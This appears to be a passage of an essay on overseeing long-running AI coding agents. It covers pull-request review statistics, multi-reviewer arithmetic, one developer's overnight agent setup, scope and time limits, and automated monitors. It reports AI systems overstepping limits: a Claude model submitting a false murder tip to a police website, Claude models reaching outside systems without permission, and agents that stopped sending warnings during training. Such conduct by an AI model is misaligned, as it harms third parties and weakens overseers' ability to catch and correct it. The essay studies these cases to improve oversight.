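Many of the unseen actions in a long stretch have no outside effect until someone approves them. If the overnight agent makes all its changes on a branch and opens a pull request at 06:00, the company's software is unchanged from the evening before. The developer who reviews the request at 09:00 has the information, authority and means to reject it, and as much time as the schedule allows. That review is a good opportunity to stop the combined result of all 1,440 actions, so they don't amount to 1,440 missed opportunities.

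This is a strong objection for coding agents, and it explains why developers can reasonably leave them unattended for longer than an agent that trades shares. But it applies only to effects that go through the pull request. Comments on issues, emails, forms submitted on other organisations' websites and computing charges take effect immediately.

A pull request also shows only what changed in the code, not everything the agent did. If the agent copied customer records into a test file at midnight and deleted the file an hour later, the final change may contain no sign of it. The reviewer would have to read the transcript to find out, which takes longer, and many reviewers won't open it.

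### How people review agents' pull requests

Whether one review at the end can replace many checks along the way depends on how well people review. Researchers can study this because many open-source projects keep their pull requests public. In 2025, Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced AIDev, a dataset of pull requests written by agents. According to *VeeReview* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

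Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 agentic pull requests from popular projects, kept the 9,799 on which a person had commented, and read 717 of those by hand. Of the 364 that developers had merged, or accepted into the main code, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made changes. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer edited the code directly. The rest were unclear.

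Reviewers were involved in this way in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues suggest that some projects' stricter review habits explain part of the gap.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) similarly found that only 22% of accepted pull requests from agents (1,501 of 6,819) had any review comments. Those had about six comments each, so reviewers discussed them in some detail.

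Silence from reviewers is hard to interpret, so these figures may make review look worse than it was. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same trace as one who reads nothing, and the developer may have tested the change before opening the pull request. However, Peralta and colleagues' figure is also biased toward making review look better, because they had already removed 595 merged pull requests on which no person had commented.

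People don't comment much on each other's code either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes Khelifi and colleagues' comparison of pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. People intervened in a smaller share of the agents' requests, but the median request in both groups had no comments on specific lines of code. When reviewers stepped in on agents' work, they mostly gave guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions.

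Reviewers also reject many of the changes that agents propose, whereas users approve permission prompts almost automatically. *VeeReview* cites a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which developers turned down 46.41% of agents' proposed fixes. But a rejection doesn't always mean that the reviewer found a fault. Of the 353 rejected requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 35.7% had failed visibly, for instance in a test, 31.2% were duplicates, out of date or otherwise unwanted, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Since 37% of the reviewed requests were rejected, reviewers or tests visibly caught a failure in roughly 13% of all reviewed requests.

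None of these studies measures how many faults reviewers missed, which matters most for the argument. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in agents' pull requests, with the project's consent, and comparing how many get through after 20-minute and eight-hour runs. The evidence so far supports the claim that later review is often light, but not that it is always too shallow to catch serious mistakes.

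### More than one reviewer

A record has an advantage over live supervision, because several people can read it, each looking for something different. The developer can check the code, the accountant the dates on old invoices and a security specialist the agent's access to customer data. If each reviewer independently catches a fault with probability c, the chance that at least one of k reviewers catches it is

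P = 1 − (1 − c)<sup>k</sup>

Three reviewers who each catch 40% of faults would together catch 78%. One person watching the agent live would have to be extremely alert to catch as many.

In practice reviewers aren't independent. If all three read only the agent's summary and it omits the fault, all three miss it. They may also each assume that somebody else has read the difficult part. Assigning each reviewer a different question helps with both problems. The formula also holds only if all three read the record before the change takes effect, which is easy to arrange for a pull request but impossible for an email the agent has already sent.

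### Five months with eight repositories

Dan Holloran, a software developer, set up a small computer that starts Claude Code five times a day, including at 01:05 and 06:05, to work on eight code repositories. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes what it took to supervise the agents.

At the start of each run, one agent lists tasks, beginning with broken code in any project's main version. It hands each task to another agent, which works on its own copy of the code. That agent must run the project's tests and send its changes to a separate reviewing model before it may open a pull request. The reviewer sees only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, because Holloran found that a model reviewing its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself. The review repeats until the reviewer has no more objections.

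The agents use an account that can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them, so nothing reaches the main code without Holloran's approval. A request for review arrives only after all automatic tests have passed. Each pull request includes a record of the tests, the number of review rounds and any objections the agent skipped, with its reasons. Holloran reads the skipped objections first. When an agent needs a decision, it writes a numbered question in a shared file, and later runs can refer to it.

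This arrangement addresses much of the worry about late and shallow review, because the agent's work takes effect only after a person approves it, and the record shows that person which points are doubtful. But review can still be hurried. One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If "a few" means three and he took no breaks, he spent an average of less than six minutes on each. That may be enough for small changes that have already passed through automatic tests, but it leaves little time to question a design.

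Holloran doesn't report how many merged changes later turned out to be wrong, so we can't tell whether six minutes was enough. The account is also a single report, by an experienced developer who built the projects and knows them well. A manager who receives 36 requests about unfamiliar code would have a much harder job. With enough agents, the number of pull requests becomes a bigger problem than the length of any one run, because adding agents doesn't give a person more time to read.

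### A false tip, found after 72 days

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the police site, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about the case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

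| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

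Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in the report as minimal. That seems fair, but Anthropic's oversight did not produce this result. The police site's spam filter stopped the tip 72 days before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

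The case supports the argument in a way the overnight run doesn't, because nobody had a reason to open this run's record. A developer who leaves an agent working at 22:00 wants the result and will look for it in the morning. In an automated test on random web pages, nobody was waiting for the result of any particular run. The agent may have been unattended for only minutes. The delay came from how long the record went unread, and limiting the length of each run would not have changed that.

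Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also switched off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. These measures protect other websites in future. By 28 September, little could be done about the original tip except to tell the police, which took another nine days.

Another case took even longer to surface. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems without permission. Anthropic found three of these incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which had happened in January. Anthropic found that one in August while preparing records for METR to examine.

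Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. No team of people could read that many transcripts, so without models most of this work would go unreviewed. Stored transcripts also let Anthropic investigate the January incident and tell those affected, although seven months late.

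The results of a search like this depend on what people look for. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and discovered the false tip 19 days later. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the security incidents. But someone who read only the first report could have put too much confidence in its findings. Searching old transcripts is a good way to learn what went wrong, but to prevent harm, the search has to run while the agent is working, or at least before its actions take effect.

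### Limits that act without a person

Some safeguards work at any hour, even if no one notices a problem. A scope limit restricts what the agent can reach, a budget limits what it can spend and a time limit ends the run. GitHub's 59-minute limit on sessions would stop an agent that takes three actions a minute after 177 actions. The account that can't merge code is a scope limit on Holloran's agents.

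Limits like these are the best evidence that something can make up for missing oversight. They can cap the damage from a mistake nobody foresaw, as long as someone foresaw the kind of action that would do the damage. An agent limited to five emails a night can't send a wrong message to 10,000 customers, whatever caused the error.

These limits don't make the work correct, though. The invoice agent could stay within them and still change the shared date function, and with it every old invoice. Only a test for old invoices or a person who knows about them would catch this. A time limit also adds no oversight if the next session starts automatically, because eight sessions in a row with nobody checking in between are still one long unattended stretch.

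Automated monitors are a middle option between fixed limits and human reviewers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company had paused internal use of a long-running model because of unwanted behaviour, and later restored limited access with a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. Such a monitor can let the user oversee a stretch that would otherwise go unattended, if the user is awake and knows enough to judge the alert. The agent's own warnings could do the same, but they are a weaker safeguard, since the agents in Avalon-M1 largely stopped sending them in some scenarios as training went on.

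A company can use all this to decide how long an agent may work unseen. Let r be the number of actions an hour, q the share that take effect at once and can't be reversed, p the chance that such an action is wrong, and c the average damage if it is. The expected damage over u hours is

D = u · r · q · p · c

If an agent takes 180 actions an hour and 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's study, then with illustrative values of 5% for p and $500 for c, the expected damage is $36 an hour. That comes to $12 for a 20-minute run and $288 for an eight-hour night. A company willing to risk $100 between checks should have someone check after about 2 hours and 45 minutes.

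The average loss per night doesn't show how uneven the losses can be. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions tends to repeat the same mistake, so a single night may cost thousands even if most nights cost nothing. A cap on the number of irreversible actions protects against such a night better than more frequent checks do.

If the harness holds every irreversible action until someone approves it, q is zero for the unattended stretch, and the formula no longer limits its length. The limit is then how much work the developer can review properly in the morning. By the same reasoning, a short run can need more supervision than a long one. Releasing the invoice fix takes five minutes and perhaps 15 actions, but one of them changes what customers receive, so the manager should read the change before the agent starts.
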